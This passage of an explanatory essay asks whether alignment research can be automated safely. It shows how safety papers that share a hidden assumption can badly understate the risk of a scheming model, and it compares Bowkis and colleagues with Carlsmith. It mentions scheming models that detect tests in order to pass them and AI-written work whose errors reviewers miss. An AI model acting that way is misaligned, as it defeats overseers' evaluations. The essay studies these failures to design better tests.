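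(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049

The developer multiplies the odds by 59,049 and gets about 236,000 to 1. The risk is 0.0004%.

Now suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the results would look favourable whether the model was scheming or not. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

0.9 × 1/59,049 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

Together, the ten papers multiply the odds by only 1/0.1, or 10. The odds become 40 to 1, so the risk is 1 in 41, or 2.4%. A developer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 6,000.

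| Favourable papers | Risk if independent | Risk if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

After the fifth paper, more papers of the same kind add little, and even a thousand would leave the risk at 2.4%. An eleventh paper with the same threefold strength that did not depend on the assumption would cut it to 0.8%. Research that reduced the chance of the assumption being false from 10% to 1% would cut it to about 0.25%. A developer with cheap agents could easily order the thousand papers instead, because each would be a competent study with an encouraging result.

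The 10% also has to be the probability that the assumption fails if the model is scheming. Suppose the papers assume that the model cannot recognise tests. That may be a safe assumption about most models, but a scheming model has a reason to look for signs of a test. If the assumption would fail half the time for such a model, the ten papers only double the odds against scheming, and the risk is still 11%.

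In practice the developer isn't given a list of shared assumptions. Some are obvious, such as when two papers use the same tool. Others go unnoticed because everyone in the field makes them, as when several makers of logarithm tables copied wrong entries from the same source. Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, so that people have fewer connections to trace. But then the developer has to trust the agent's choice of papers.

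### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. He also begins with agents that are not scheming, and also thinks some research is much harder to evaluate than the rest, but he differs on how much of the work is that hard to evaluate.

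In some research, he says, people mostly ask whether a number went up, as Anthropic did when it scored agents on weak-to-strong supervision. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. These questions are fuzzier, but biologists and physicists have a good record of answering them because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and forecasting about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have often disagreed for centuries.

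Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, regardless of how much imagination it took to produce. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

On this view, much alignment research is normal science. Researchers who train a model to hide a goal and then test whether auditors can find it are running an experiment. They can also repeat it at computer speed and look inside the model, which few biologists can do with an animal's brain. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to solve similar evaluation problems, so alignment researchers may be able to borrow their solutions.

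Carlsmith then argues that agents doing this empirical work could help people evaluate the conceptual work. Suppose physicists who know little string theory use AI to work on a question that string theorists recently answered, and the AI has never seen the answer. If the physicists get the right answer with one method of supervision and the wrong one with another, they have learned which method to trust. Agents could run thousands of such trials. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of help let people find them.

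People can use evidence about the worker as well as the work. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. Researchers could study how a model behaves on tasks they can check, and use this to decide how far to trust it on tasks they can't. Boyle similarly chose Papin for his experience. Carlsmith notes that people usually have good reason to think a colleague is doing their best, and that such evidence is harder to get for an AI.

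He concedes two points that bring him close to Bowkis and colleagues. The first is that a failed experiment elsewhere usually wastes time and money, while a flawed safety argument may leave no chance to try again. The second is that the safety argument is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first agents as good as top human researchers, without needing major conceptual advances that they cannot test.

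*Automation collapse*, a 2024 essay from the safety-cases team at the AI Security Institute, addresses that point. If an agent invents a new way to train safe models, and people check the method only by looking at experimental results, they still need an argument for why those experiments would have revealed an unsafe model. If people have to write that argument themselves, they have automated the experiments but not the hardest part of the work. If the agent writes it, people still have to check the agent's reasoning. Carlsmith's empirical research could improve the argument, but people would still need one.

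### Evidence that would help to decide

Both sides propose much the same experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and data from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, which is close to Carlsmith's string theory trial. The projects have to be that recent so that the agents don't already know the results. For example, an agent given NASA's 1984 satellite data today would already know about the ozone hole.

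A researcher could collect 100 such questions and ask for an overall conclusion on each, with a probability that it is right. Some conclusions would come from agents under human review and others from people working alone. If the agents and their reviewers are 95% confident each time, they should be wrong about 5 times. If that confidence is justified and the questions are unrelated, they would make 12 or more errors less than once in 200 tries, so that many errors would support Bowkis and colleagues. About 5 errors would support Carlsmith, especially if the people working alone did no better.

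That experiment would not show why a team had failed. To test whether reviewers miss more of an AI's errors than a person's, the researcher could mix reports by people and by agents, hide who wrote them, and have outside experts identify the errors in both. If reviewers caught 80% of the human errors and only 50% of the agents', the argument about training on approval would have much better support.

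The ten-paper problem needs its own test. A researcher could write sets of papers about an invented model, build one shared flaw into some of the sets, and ask teams to estimate the risk. The researcher would know the correct answer because the sets would follow a known calculation. A team that reported 0.0004% instead of 2.4% would be making the mistake that Bowkis and colleagues describe. If teams could learn to avoid this mistake, and then avoided it with kinds of flaws they had not seen in training, Carlsmith's position would look stronger.

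None of these tests can directly support the confidence a developer would want before releasing a very capable model. To show that assessments are wrong less than 1% of the time, a researcher would need about 300 questions assessed without a mistake, and alignment research may not have that many suitable questions. The questions it does have are also ones that somebody managed to answer, so they are probably easier than the ones a release decision would depend on.
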